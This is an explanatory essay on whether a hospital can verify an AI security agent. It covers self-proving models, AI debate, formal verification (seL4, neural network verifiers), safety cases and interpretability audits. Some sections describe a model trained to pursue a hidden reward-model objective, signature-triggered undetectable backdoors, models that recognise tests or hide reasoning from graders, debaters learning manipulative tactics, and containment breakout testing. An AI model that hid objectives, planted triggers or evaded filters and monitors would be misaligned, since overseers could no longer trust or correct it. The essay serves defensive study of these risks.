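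Amit and colleagues tested this on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 210 and 45 it is 15. The proof consists of two more numbers, here −1 and 5, because

(−1 × 210) + (5 × 45) = 15.

Because 5 × 45 − 210 = 15, any number that divides both 210 and 45 must also divide 15. Since 15 itself divides both, no larger number can. The verifier needs only a few lines of arithmetic and never accepts a wrong answer.

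They trained small networks on pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Answers with accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for convincing the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted proofs with some of the working shown | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Even the best self-proving model gave some correct answers that it could not prove. A user would have to reject those along with the wrong ones, or ask again. The soundness guarantee does not depend on how the training went. A separate theorem about whether training will succeed needs strong assumptions. One is that the model's chance of reproducing the accepted proofs has a simple mathematical shape, with no local peaks below the maximum. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not hold in general for deep neural networks.

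A self-proving model would be useful to a hospital under attack because an attacker who chooses the inputs cannot get a wrong answer past the verifier more often than s allows. He can still make the model fail to prove its answers, which could stop work. People also have to design a verifier for each kind of task, and current training methods require a separate model for each task. Nobody has a verifier that can check whether a response to an intrusion is the best one.

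### Letting two models argue

Debate is meant to work without an exact specification. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue for opposing answers before a human judge. The hope is that the honest debater can point out the flaw in a false argument, so the judge only has to assess that flaw. The second prover had the honest debater's role in the dispute over the million log entries.

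They proved that, if both debaters play as well as possible, a limited judge can settle the same very large class of problems as a verifier with one prover. Their proof also covers computations that consult human judgement, which the classical single-prover proof does not. Using the theorem in practice requires more, and Chen and colleagues list three conditions: the debaters must have the right incentives, they must be equally able, and one of them must be truthful. Without a truthful prover, both could have agreed on the same false total, and the verifier would never have looked at an entry.

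A hospital might fail to meet the last condition by using two copies of one model, since an email that corrupted the first could corrupt the second. Equal ability may not be enough either. Researchers have described obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument whose flaw is very hard to find, even for an opponent who knows it exists.

The mathematics of interactive proofs also assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, but people make mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The 507 participants in the human experiments were not experts in the subjects debated, which included supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms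 built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate, and then chose again.

Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The initial score was expected to be low because Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Accuracy did not improve when participants instead questioned a single adviser, who might be arguing for either side. Groups using weighted votes reached 65.3%. That is a real gain for people assessing unfamiliar science, but this level of accuracy is far too low for deciding whether to disconnect a drug pump.

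With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance could more easily explain the fall than the rise. A hospital that wanted to replace its technicians with a cheaper AI judge therefore could not assume that debate would help.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps a weaker judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two.

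In the pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but these two features plausibly explain the improvement. A useful critic of a program gave an input on which the program failed. The judge could work through that input, so the critic's argument became something close to a proof.

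Almost all of this difference came from their critics' first statements, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train models as well as to judge them, found that an extra round did help when the judge was weak. But the extra round also made the debater more aggressive, and its rebuttals began to include bold type, capital letters and accusations against its opponent. If such tactics sway a judge, training will teach a model to use them.

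The hospital could still use a critic with little effort. Before a technician approved a risky update, a second model from a different developer would look for a reason to reject it. The technician would act on an objection only after reproducing the problem. If the critic found no problem, that would be weak evidence that the update was safe.

### Certifying an answer or certifying the agent

Proofs and debates of this kind certify only a particular answer. Freivalds' check shows that C is the right product, whether or not the person who supplied it is trustworthy, but it doesn't show whether that person's later answers will be right.

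Other certificates cover more than one answer, or something other than correctness. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes proofs of how a developer trained a model and proofs that a particular model produced a particular output. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) describes how a prover can show that a learned model performs nearly as well as the best in its class, on average over a distribution of examples.

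| What the prover shows | What remains open |
|---|---|
| This answer meets a stated criterion | All other answers, and whatever else the system did |
| This model produced this output | Whether the output is any good |
| The developer trained the model on these data with these settings | What the model learned |
| The model's average error is close to the best possible for its class | Rare inputs and inputs that an attacker chooses |

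The last of these comes closest to certifying a system, but an average does not limit what an attacker can do with one bad input.

Certifying answers is enough for some of the hospital's work. Suppose the agent proposes new firewall rules but cannot install them. A separate program checks whether the rules would let any message from the visitors' network reach a drug pump, and installs them only if they would not. Even if the agent were incompetent, or an attacker controlled it completely, it could not open that route. The hospital gets this protection without learning anything about the agent's disposition.

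This works because the hospital can state the requirement exactly, the program checks the proposal before it takes effect, and the agent cannot affect the network in any other way. If the agent also holds an administrator's password, it can bypass the check. If the requirement is incomplete, the agent can satisfy it and still do damage, for example by blocking messages from the laboratory to the wards. The hospital would need to list the connections that must stay open as well as those that must stay closed.

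Repairs meet these conditions less well. The certificate covers only what the criterion states, and patches for the AI Cyber Challenge's flaws often passed the automatic checks but were still wrong.

Some tasks produce no answer to certify. If the agent reports an intruder, it can attach the log entries for a technician to check, but if it notices the intruder and reports nothing, the technician has nothing to check. Similarly, a flaw report can include an input that crashes the program, but a report that no flaws remain can't include comparable evidence. The hospital could therefore use certificates to prevent many harmful actions, but it would still depend on the agent to watch for problems and report them. In an emergency, it might also have to let the agent act before anyone could check the action.

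### Reading the network itself

The hospital would like to know what the agent is disposed to do in the rest of its work, but the agent may recognise questions from outside as a test. Interpretability research instead examines a network's internal numbers to try to find out what the network represents and how it reaches its outputs.

Developers can see all of these numbers but have difficulty understanding them. As a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of values called activations. A single value often responds to several unrelated things, such as a legal term, a kind of recipe and a line of code. Researchers commonly separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a very large set. They then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and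 try to work out what it represents.

Researchers can test their interpretation of a feature by changing it. If a feature seems to represent the belief that a situation is fake, they can suppress it and see whether the agent behaves differently. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it covers only the features the autoencoder has found and the situations the researchers have tried. A hospital that found no "betray the hospital" feature could not conclude that the agent would never betray it. The network might represent the idea in a form the autoencoder missed, or arrive at the behaviour without representing it as betrayal.

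One way to test such methods is to plant something in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even when this made the answers worse for users. They first gave it invented documents describing quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these quirks. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents.

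Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three teams had access to the model's internal numbers and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to get the model to reveal it. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

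This is good evidence that inspection can reveal a disposition that an outside examiner misses. A hospital that buys access to a commercial model is usually in the fourth team's position, so it would have to rely on the developer or on an independent auditor with deeper access.

The success rate is harder to draw conclusions from. A method that worked only 37% of the time would succeed in three out of three independent trials about once in 20 attempts, and these trials were not fully independent, because all the teams examined the same model. Planting the objective had also left documents about reward models in the training data, where a team could search for them. An objective that arose by accident during training might leave no such evidence. And since the teams examined no harmless model, the exercise does not show how often auditors would report an objective that isn't there.

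### Behaviour that no efficient inspection can find

Better tools will find more, but even they will have a limit. A dishonest developer can build a backdoor into a model, which is a secret way to make it give an output of the attacker's choice. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed that such a backdoor can be hidden from every efficient examiner if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

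One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The dishonest developer adds a check to the model. If the input contains a valid signature, the model does what the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. An examiner who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference. For a typical signature scheme, that would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or around 10²² years at a billion attempts a second. The honest agent and the corrupted one would give the same responses to all the hospital's forged emails.

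An examiner who could read the network's internal numbers might notice the added check. But for some simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues described another backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has the complete network and all its training data. Finding it would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

These are worst cases that somebody has to build deliberately. Ordinary training rewards a model for doing its tasks, which shouldn't lead it to develop a signature check with a secret key. The faults that training does produce have so far been much easier to find, as AISI's tests of safeguards showed. The stronger construction also applies to networks far simpler than a large language model. The result therefore doesn't show that inspecting an honestly trained agent is hopeless, or that the audit's three successful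 teams were lucky.

It does rule out a general guarantee that inspection will find whatever is there, and the hospital has to consider dishonest suppliers as well as accidents. A criminal who bribed one of the developer's engineers could build the worst case. To exclude that, the hospital would need evidence about how the developer trained the model and who could interfere. A certificate of the data and settings might not be enough, because in the stronger construction the dishonest developer runs the ordinary training procedure on the ordinary data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses.

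## Could mathematical proof replace testing?

A hospital can prove that its firewall blocks every message from the visitors' network to a drug pump. A similar proof about the agent would settle the universal claims that testing leaves open and rule out any backdoor that could make the agent break the proved rule. But several recent papers argue, largely from a theorem published in 1953, that nobody can obtain such a proof for an AGI.

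### Rice's theorem

By Henry Gordon Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of its behavior. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never opens remote access" is a property of a program's behavior, while "has fewer than 100 lines" describes only how the program is written.

The proof uses the halting problem. Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose somebody claims to have a checker that determines, for every program, whether it ever opens remote access. Take any program P and any input w, and write this agent:

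```
agent(email):
    run P on w, in isolation
    open remote access
```

"In isolation" means that nothing P does affects anything outside. If P stops on w, the agent reaches the second line and opens remote access, whatever the email contains. If P never stops, the agent stays on the first line forever and never opens remote access. The checker's result for the agent therefore shows whether P stops on w. Since this works for every P and w, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A similar construction with a different second line works for any other non-trivial property.

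The theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program and always gives a definite, correct answer. It does not prevent a proof about one program. For example, if P just prints the date, anyone can see that the agent above will open remote access.

A checker may also answer "unknown". A commenter on *Security Mindset*, a LessWrong forum post about software security and AI, pointed out that the halting problem doesn't rule out a checker that confirms some programs as secure, rejects others with a reason, and sends the rest back for improvement. The hospital could install only the confirmed programs. It would then turn away some harmless ones, and the checker would be useless if nearly all of them were turned away. Rice's theorem doesn't determine how many useful programs a good checker could confirm. The commenter thought it could confirm almost all the programs people want to run,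 but called the work "fiendishly difficult".

Programmers can also write the program in a way that makes the proof easier. For example, if every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions, every program stops, and the halting problem does not arise. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommend this approach for AI. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but argue that developers could build provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They also want a guarantee that the system always stops.

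Combinations of actions need to be proved safe, as well as each action alone. For example, it is acceptable for an agent to read a patient's file to make a backup, or to send an email to order a spare part. But an agent that does one after the other could email the file to a stranger.

### Does a finite machine escape?

Rice's theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory, but the hospital's computers have a fixed amount. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. With no further input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. A checker could settle any question about its behaviour by following it long enough. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so this method is impractical for all but the smallest systems.

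In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concedes that a checker could in principle decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but he gives two reasons why this does not help. First, the check may take impossibly long, because the hardest cases belong to a class of problems that computer scientists believe has no fast solution. Second, a guarantee for a system that can change itself must cover every finite configuration it might take, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can even list all the statements that hold in every finite structure.

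Both results are correct, but neither prevents the hospital from proving something about its own agent. A problem can be impossibly hard in some cases and easy in many others, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that not every safety requirement is hard to check. Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies to finite structures with no upper limit on size, whereas an agent that rewrites itself on the hospital's servers is limited to versions that fit on them. If the hospital buys more servers, it can require a new proof before connecting them.

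A proof also doesn't have to go through the states one by one. Suppose a pump controller contains the line "dose = the smaller of the requested dose and 5". If the rest of the program doesn't change the result, a one-step proof shows that the dose never exceeds 5 for any request, however many states the controller has.

### What changes when a system modifies itself?

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program into its successor. He counts a program that never answers as unsafe. He proves that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its successor will have the same safety status. The result holds when Φ depends only on what a program does, turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and keeps a program that never answers unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps the same safety status under Φ".

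From this he concludes that a certificate of safety can last only if the system has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general. The second claim follows from his definition of AGI, which includes open-ended self-modification. But a system can have general problem-solving ability without rewriting its program. The hospital agent could learn by keeping notes while its program stayed fixed. The same rule would still determine its next action from everything it had read so far, so a proof that covered every possible history would cover whatever the agent learned.

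If the agent does rewrite its program, the hospital can restrict the changes. A small, separate checker could install a new version only if it came with a valid proof that it had the required property. If the first version has the property, then by induction every later version has it too. The checker would reject some good updates, but it would never need to decide for every program whether it has the property. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting Φ to a small set of permitted changes avoids his theorem, though it rules out some self-improvement.

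He also warns that a new version may start work before anyone has finished checking it. The hospital can avoid this by running the old version until the check is complete. However, the agent must not be able to alter the checker, and people must have independent reasons to trust it. The commenter who defended checkers points out that Löb's theorem limits what a proof system can prove about its own reliability.

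Gumbau Mezquita also applies his argument to practical verification. He claims that any verifier that finishes must examine only a finite part of a system's behaviour, so a developer could build a system that behaves well on that part and badly elsewhere. This is true of a tester who looks only at outputs, but a verifier can read the program. The line that limits the pump's dose is enough to prove that the dose stays within the limit for infinitely many requests.

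His argument about supervision has the same weakness. He claims that only another AGI could adequately check an AGI, so the second would need a third, and so on without end. But a proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, so it can be short and simple even when a far more capable system found the proof.

### Can anyone certify that a system is an AGI?

In a paper that names no journal or conference, Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no program can take the description of any agent and always determine correctly whether it is an AGI. The theorem applies because, under his definition, whether an agent is an AGI depends only on how it behaves across a stated distribution of tasks, and some agents qualify while others do not. It follows that an agent cannot reliably certify itself or a successor as an AGI either.

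Majumdar's conclusion does not follow from his definitions. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that never stop, but he admits only agents that stay within fixed limits on time, memory and computation. If there are finitely many tasks with known probabilities, and every agent must finish each task within a time limit, a certifier can run the agent on every task. If the agent or the task uses random numbers, the certifier can go through every possible sequence. It can then calculate the agent's scores exactly and compare them with the pass marks.

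This calculation could take longer than the age of the universe, so no certifier might be able to finish it in a realistic amount of time. That would not establish Majumdar's theorem, which is meant to rule out a certifier even with unlimited time. An infinite family of tasks might make the question undecidable again, but showing this would require a new proof using only agents that respect the limits.

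### A question the system cannot answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) make a more careful argument in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They thank anonymous reviewers but do not name a journal or conference. They define three properties of a system that may answer a question or abstain.

- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people trusts the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
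- The system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance above zero of solving it too.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three properties. The simplest version of the proof uses a system A that always finishes and always gives the same output for the same input. A's task is to determine whether programs stop. Consider this program, G:

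```
G:
    if A(G) is "G always stops", loop forever
    otherwise, stop
```

If A answers that G always stops, G runs forever, so A is wrong. An accurate A must therefore give some other answer, and then G stops. People who assume that A is accurate can use this reasoning to prove that G stops, but A cannot give the correct answer. The full proof also covers systems that use random numbers or don't always finish.

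Panigrahy and Sharan point out that training an improved system A′ to answer correctly about G doesn't solve the problem, because a new program that consults A′ will defeat A′ in the same way. A time limit doesn't solve it either. For any number of steps T, some program provably does not stop within T steps, but an accurate A that runs for slightly less than T steps has to abstain on it. The short proof of this also assumes that A is accurate.

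The theorem is correct under these definitions, but the definition of human-level reasoning is too strict for the hospital's purposes. Suppose a technician, Alice, never gives a wrong answer, and her colleagues know this. They ask her, "Is it true that you won't answer yes to this question?" If she says yes, she is wrong, so she won't say yes. Her colleagues can therefore prove that the correct answer is yes, but because Alice won't give that answer, she does not reason at a human level by this definition.

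The hospital wants an agent comparable to its administrators on serious incidents. Such an agent could be accurate and trusted and still abstain when asked about a program designed to contradict it. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that their result concerns worst cases and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

An attacker could still send the hospital such a program. The theorem has been extended to the question of whether a program ever does something harmful, provided that the system answering the question always finishes and does no harm itself. Suppose the agent checks an update containing code that asks the agent about that same update, then wipes the pharmacy database if the agent calls it harmless. An accurate agent would answer "don't know". If the hospital rejected every update that the agent could not approve, it would reject this one, which nobody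 needed.

### What people have proved about a working system

An operating system's kernel controls memory and decides which programs may communicate, so a fault in it can undermine every other protection. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers proved that its code, written in the programming language C, does what a mathematical specification requires. They connected the specification to the code through intermediate descriptions, showing at each stage that the more detailed version does only what the more abstract one allows.

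According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), this proof rules out crashes and undefined behaviour, meaning operations whose results the C language does not specify. Later proofs cover confidentiality and integrity, which broadly mean that a program cannot read or change information unless the access rules permit it. Testing cannot establish universal claims like these.

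Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that the verified kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly code. The proofs run to about 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 for each line of C. The original verification took about 20 person-years, and people have to update the proofs whenever the kernel changes.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions. The original proof assumed that the processor followed its specification, that the assembly code was correct, and that the compiler correctly translated C into processor instructions. Later work compared the translated program with the C code for some processors, which reduced the need to trust the compiler. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so the time an operation takes might still reveal information to a program.

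In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that use such timing differences to read data the processor was supposed to protect. The commenter who defended checkers had tried to work out how to prove software free of these leaks, assuming that all the components underneath had none, but "got mostly nowhere". The two attacks showed that attackers can exploit something a proof leaves out, though they did not reveal an error in the reasoning of seL4's proof.

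A kernel like this would help the hospital no matter how its agent tended to behave. The hospital could run the agent and the pump controller on the same machine, in separate compartments with no permission to communicate. Under the proof's assumptions, even an agent taken over by an attacker could not alter the controller's memory. But if the hospital allowed the agent to send dose instructions to the controller, the kernel would not stop it from sending an instruction for a fatal dose.

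Few organisations can simply switch to such a kernel, because so much of their software depends on existing systems. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann listed seL4 among several promising efforts that industry had not yet widely adopted. They suggested growing secure systems alongside old ones, much as building codes require owners to reinforce old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate.

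### Can AI write the proofs?

AI could make proofs easier to write, and its mistakes matter less in proofs than in most of its work. seL4's proofs are in Isabelle/HOL, a language whose checker verifies every step. If a model writes a bad proof, the checker rejects it, and the hospital loses only the time spent on the attempt. An attacker who controlled the model could not get a false theorem accepted without also finding a flaw in the checker.

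Zhang and colleagues trained a model called AutoReal-Prover on explanations of individual steps in existing seL4 proofs. They then gave it 660 theorems from the project, along with relevant definitions and previously proved results. It proved 341 of them, or 51.67%. It also proved 243 of 451 theorems from three security-related projects outside seL4, including one about a method of encryption. The model has about seven billion parameters, which is small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers.

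The best earlier result on seL4 was 27.06%, from GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems, so the two percentages do not measure the improvement precisely. Zhang and colleagues removed the test theorems' proofs from their own training data, but seL4's proofs have been public for years, and the general model they started from may already have been trained on some of them. The three outside projects are public too, so the results on them do not remove this doubt.

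Results also depend on what counts as success. *PROMISE* (2026), which tests another method on 223 seL4 theorems, counts a proof only if it completes the immediate goal and the whole surrounding theory still passes the checker. The hospital would want this stricter rule, just as it wants a software repair to leave everything else working. In an example from the paper on neuro-symbolic proofs, two reasoning models recognised a seL4 problem and chose some relevant steps, but could not complete the proof after about a minute of reasoning.

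Proving half the theorems saves less than half the cost of a project. People had already chosen the theorems, stated them exactly and arranged many of the supporting results, and the 319 that AutoReal-Prover failed to prove are probably harder on average than the rest. The checker protects the hospital from a bad proof but not from a badly stated theorem. If the specification of a backup program omits the requirement that someone can restore the files, a correct proof will not reveal the omission.

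### How large a network can anyone verify?

seL4's code is small, and people wrote it with the proof in mind. The agent's behaviour comes mostly from a neural network, and researchers have developed separate methods for proving properties of networks. They begin with a range for each input and work out the range of values that each layer could produce. If the final range contains only acceptable outputs, the property holds for every input in the original range.

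The calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a network calculates x − x. The answer is always 0, but a method that treats the two copies of x separately can conclude only that the answer lies between −1 and 1. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. Better methods keep track of how values depend on each other, or split the problem into smaller cases and prove each separately. If a network has k units that could each be on or off, there can be up to 2ᵏ cases.

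An annual competition compares the leading tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's networks and the properties to be proved. The tools can time out, so the sizes in this table show what they attempted, which may be larger than what they verified.

| Network's task | Parameters | Example of a property to prove |
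|---|---|---|
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate lies in an expected range when the sensor readings lie in given ranges |
| Classifying images (two small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | Changing every input value by up to 1/255 leaves the classification the same |
| Managing databases and video streams | 33,000–37 million | A larger input produces a larger output |
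| Classifying images with VGGNet16 | 138 million | Changing selected pixels slightly leaves the classification the same |

Transformers matter most for the hospital, because language models are transformers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the larger of the two transformers in the table. The researchers who proposed those two kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are so difficult to verify. Another set of networks in the competition, used for generating images, includes transformers and has networks with up to 68 million parameters, but each network has only five inputs.

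The properties proved are also modest. The two small transformers classify only about 60% and 62% of ordinary images correctly, and a proof that small changes to an image leave the answer the same can hold even when that answer is wrong. Each proof also covers only small changes to one image, whereas the hospital wants to know about every email.

Even the proof tools can be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Many tools analyze a network as if its numbers were exact, but a computer running the network rounds them. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such numerical details can change the classification of a case very close to the boundary.

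*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests its method on transformers with between 1,200 and 265,000 parameters. The method takes about 54 seconds per sample on the largest of these. On BERT-tiny, a small language model with roughly four million parameters, it certified between 90% and 96.7% of 30 samples against small changes to the input, depending on the settings.

The number of possible inputs also makes language models hard to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every text up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of length 100. Verification becomes practical only when the permitted inputs have a structure, such as a fixed format for orders, that lets the verifier reason about many at once.

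Developers could instead limit how sharply a network's output can change when its input changes. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, such limits reduce accuracy and produce guarantees too weak to justify the loss. Supplier emails have no fixed format, so the hospital currently has no practical way to prove that no email will manipulate its agent.

Mathematical proof can establish something narrower outside the network, as it does with the firewall. If the system that controls remote access accepts only requests carrying a technician's digital signature, a manipulated agent that can't reach the technician's key could request access but not grant it.

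### The case for provable safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only way to guarantee that people keep control of AGI. Testing can miss a strategy that only a more intelligent system would think of, but a system can't make a false theorem true, however intelligent it is. They expected AI to make this approach feasible by finding proofs and helping people extract understandable programs from neural networks. People would then need to trust only the proof checker and the assumptions behind the proof.

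In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, made a broader proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

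Suppose the hospital wants to let its agent disconnect machines during an attack. The world model would describe the network, the pumps and how long each pump can run without instructions. The specification might require that no pump in use loses its connection for more than two minutes. The agent would propose a plan, and the verifier would permit the plan only if it could prove that every pump in use would stay within the limit.

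Critics object that nobody has an adequate model of the world. The hospital's model might leave out a pump that someone borrowed from another ward, or a technician who unplugs a cable while the agent is working. These omissions can matter more than the quality of the proof. The total risk is limited by

P(harm) ≤ P(model is wrong) + P(harm if the model is right).

Suppose a proof shows that the chance of failure is at most one in a million if the proof's model of the system is correct. If the model has a 1% chance of being wrong, the limit on the total chance of failure is still about 1%, and a better proof would hardly change it.

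One reply is that a model can be cautious without being complete. The hospital's model could allow any pump to fail at any moment, or assume the shortest battery life the manufacturer has recorded. A plan that is safe under all these possibilities is safe as long as the truth is among them. But a more cautious model makes the verifier reject more plans, perhaps including the only one that would stop the intruder.

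A second objection, which also applies to interactive proofs, is that people cannot formally state everything they want. A plan could keep every pump connected and still harm someone. Supporters can answer that partial specifications are still worth having. In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter defends guarantees that hold while a system stays within a checked region, even though people may have forgotten to specify something else they care about. This is a good reason to prove that the agent follows the rules the hospital can write down, but such a proof gives no assurance about the rest of the agent's conduct.

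The third objection concerns the size of networks. The proposal answers this one best, because nobody has to verify the large network. A powerful model could write a small controller or a plan, and the verifier would check only that. The hospital's firewall rules already work this way, and so would the two-minute limit. But the hospital would still depend on an unverified network to detect an attack and produce a plan worth checking.

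Proof would therefore replace some of the hospital's tests and create a need for others. Before relying on the two-minute limit, technicians would have to disconnect real pumps of every model and measure how long they kept running. They would also have to check that the list of pumps was complete, and check again whenever a ward borrowed equipment, because an attacker who cannot defeat the proof may look for a pump missing from the list.

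## How are systems judged and used when these properties cannot be confirmed?

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power put systems into service without proof that they will never fail. They justify the decision with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case consists of a claim, an argument that breaks the claim into smaller steps, and evidence for each step.

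*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" means that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what risk is acceptable before developers can make their case.

A critic can defeat a safety case by showing that some of the evidence is wrong, or by accepting all the evidence and describing how the claim could still be false.

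### A short safety case for the hospital

Suppose the hospital wants to run its agent for six months and will accept a 1% chance that the agent sends patients' records to an outsider. At one consequential decision an hour, the agent would make about 4,380 decisions. If the agent's own conduct were the only protection, the hospital would have to show a failure rate below about one in 440,000 decisions. By the rule of three, this would take about 1.3 million trials without a failure.

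The hospital therefore adds a filter that inspects everything leaving the network. Its argument now has four steps.

| Step | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to send records out in at most one in 467 decisions | 1,400 clean trials in the replica | A mistake in the script that judged the trials |
| The filter misses at most one in 1,000 attempts | 3,000 staged thefts, all blocked | Staged thefts that were too easy to spot |
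| Nothing can leave except through the filter | A proof about the firewall's rules and a list of outside connections | A connection missing from the list |
| The next six months will resemble the trials | None (an assumption) | A new kind of attack, or an agent that had recognised the replica |

The agent would then make at most about nine attempts in six months, and the chance that one gets past the filter would be about 0.9%. Each of the two limits comes from a method that is right at least 95% of the time, so both hold at least 90% of the time.

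The last step and the multiplication both depend on an assumption that no test can establish in advance, because it covers messages that nobody has written yet. An agent that is good at finding flaws might look for a gap in the filter, and then all nine attempts could succeed.

If the hospital writes the assumption down, it knows what to monitor. If the filter blocks ten attempts in the first month, when the assumption was one or two at most, the hospital should stop the trial even if no records have leaked.

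### Safety cases for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for justifying a frontier training run. They cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not the model's later use inside or outside the company. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubted they could be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines' aim into rules.

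Several of the guidelines concern the assumption that tests resemble real use. Developers should track how often a model recognises a test, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. The automatic graders used in training should not see a model's written reasoning, since a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks could learn to hide what it is doing. Developers should also keep unalterable records of the agents' actions.

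The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists further requirements, including written dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He thinks the full list would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count attempted misconduct as an incident, even if it is blocked. The hospital's case needs the same rule, because blocked attempts are the earliest sign that its first step is false.

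By November OpenAI had gone further and introduced safety cases, among other processes, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of containment. OpenAI relies on containment in research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Containment is a sensible basis for a safety case because testers can attack a container directly but can only infer a model's disposition.

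OpenAI had already seen that real use can defeat an argument based on tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access.

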